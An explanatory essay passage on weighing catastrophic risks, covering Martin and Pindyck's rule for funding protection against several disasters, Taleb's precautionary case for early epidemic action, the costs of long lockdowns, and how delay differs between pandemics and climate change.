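Suppose people would permanently give up a third of their consumption to remove the risk of a terrible pandemic, and a third to remove the risk of a climate disaster. A programme to remove either risk costs 30 percent of whatever consumption is left. Each programme is worth funding alone, but funding both leaves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of consumption, for a total cost of 51 percent.

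Removing both risks is worth less than two thirds of consumption, because people who have already paid for one programme are poorer and feel each further sacrifice more. With the same attitude to risk as in step 4, Martin and Pindyck's rule for the share *w* that people would pay to remove both is

1 ÷ (1 − *w*) = 1 + *w*₁ ÷ (1 − *w*₁) + *w*₂ ÷ (1 − *w*₂)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares that they would pay to remove each risk alone. If both are a third, the right side is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and *w* is 50 percent. The two programmes together cost 51 percent, so buying both is worse than buying neither, although each passes a cost-benefit test by itself.

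The effect nearly disappears when the costs are small. If each programme is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1 percent, the two together are worth about 3.9 percent and cost 2 percent, so a society should buy both. Pandemic preparation and the cheaper emission cuts are much closer to this case than to the example with a third of consumption. Martin and Pindyck's argument is therefore a strong objection to using a small chance of catastrophe to demand enormous sacrifices for one danger, but a weak reason to neglect cheap protection against several.

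### How far precaution goes

Taleb and colleagues argue from the statistics of epidemics that governments should act against a new contagious disease before they have good evidence about it, because acting early costs little compared with delaying. In March 2020, Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions without reliable data. Taleb and colleagues replied that uncertainty is a reason to act, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off. They added that governments learn little about extreme outcomes by waiting, because these outcomes appear only when it is too late.

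The argument for early action works even without fat tails. Suppose that a new virus has a 10 percent chance of being severe, and that a severe epidemic would cost a country $1,000 billion in deaths and disruption. Quarantining travellers and limiting large gatherings for a month costs $5 billion and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the outbreak. On average, acting costs $55 billion (5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000), while waiting costs $100 billion. Acting early has the lower average cost as long as the chance of a severe virus is above 1 percent. A fat tail strengthens the case by raising the average cost of a severe epidemic above $1,000 billion.

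The case for long and expensive measures is different. Suppose that a year of closures costs $200 billion and would save $300 billion if the virus is severe and nothing if it is mild. If the chance that it is severe is 10 percent, the expected saving is only $30 billion. The closures become worth their cost if doctors then find that the virus is severe, but uncertainty alone can't justify them.

Once the fatality ratio is known, the tail is also much shorter. If 90 percent of the world's 7.8 billion people had caught the coronavirus and 1 percent of those infected had died, the toll would have been about 70 million. That is terrible, but it rules out the epidemics of 200 million deaths or more that account for most of the power law's average. Taleb and colleagues deny that tails get thinner as knowledge improves, partly because a virus can mutate. A deadlier variant is a real possibility,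 but influenza could mutate too, and few people would accept permanent restrictions because of that risk.

Restrictions may also carry a small risk of catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues want "evidence of no harm" before a society takes a risk with its survival. Governments had no such evidence when they closed schools around the world in 2020, because nobody had ever tried it. In Nordhaus's data, countries sometimes lose more than half their output within a decade. If a long shutdown slightly raised the chance of such a collapse, or of a war or famine, a consistent precautionary argument would have to count that risk too. The best reply is that a government can lift a closure within days but can't call back a virus that has spread around the world. This reply supports a short lockdown much better than a long one, because the debt and the lost schooling remain after the schools reopen.

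Taleb and colleagues largely accept this. They prefer quarantines for travellers from distant places, limits on events where one person can infect many, and cheap protection such as masks. They describe lockdowns as the result of not taking these measures in time, useful for a while at the start but capable of lasting damage. People who cite the fat tail of epidemics to defend a year of closures therefore go further than the argument's best-known advocates did.

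Cirillo and Taleb also say that governments should never base precautions on epidemic models, because their averages reassure people. But models can also project bad cases, and in March 2020 Ferguson and colleagues' projection for an unchecked epidemic pushed ministers towards stricter measures rather than reassuring them.

Climate policy also has to weigh extreme risks against each other. Weitzman asked how to compare the extreme risks of warming with those of nuclear power, storing carbon in the ocean or deliberately cooling the planet, and did not claim to know. Replacing a coal plant with wind turbines carries no comparable danger, so the precautionary case for it is much stronger than for untested ways of cooling the planet.

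### The cost of a delay

Precaution matters most when delay is expensive and mistakes are easy to reverse. The two hazards differ on both counts.

| | New epidemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Infections can double in five days | Warming adds up with each year's emissions |
| Reversing the hazard | Infections fall within weeks if contacts fall far enough | Much of the warming lasts for centuries |
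| Reversing the response | Closures can end in days, but lost schooling and debt remain | Power plants last for decades but still produce electricity |
| What waiting teaches | The fatality ratio, within weeks or months | Climate sensitivity, over decades |

An epidemic that doubles every five days grows more than 300-fold during a six-week delay. By contrast, if the world eventually follows a fixed path to zero emissions, each year of delay in starting adds the same amount, one year of today's emissions. At Bressler's rates for a cooler and a hotter path, each year of delay at pre-pandemic emission levels would cause roughly 5 to 12 million deaths by 2100.

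So no single week matters much for the climate, and governments have time to choose the most effective measures. But waiting a decade for better evidence does a great deal of harm, and the evidence comes slowly. The UN climate panel took 14 years to narrow the width of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2.5 degrees to 1.5. Weitzman saw some hope in the slowness of warming, because it gives people time to learn and change course. But he also thought that the delay between emissions and their full effect, which he put at several centuries, would severely limit what a late correction could achieve.

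Weitzman noted that spending too early can also be irreversible, since a country might build expensive clean-energy plants that turn out to be partly unnecessary. The country would still have working power stations and cleaner air. A government that closes schools for a year against a mild virus is left with much less, so it has a stronger reason to find out how dangerous the virus is before extending the closure.
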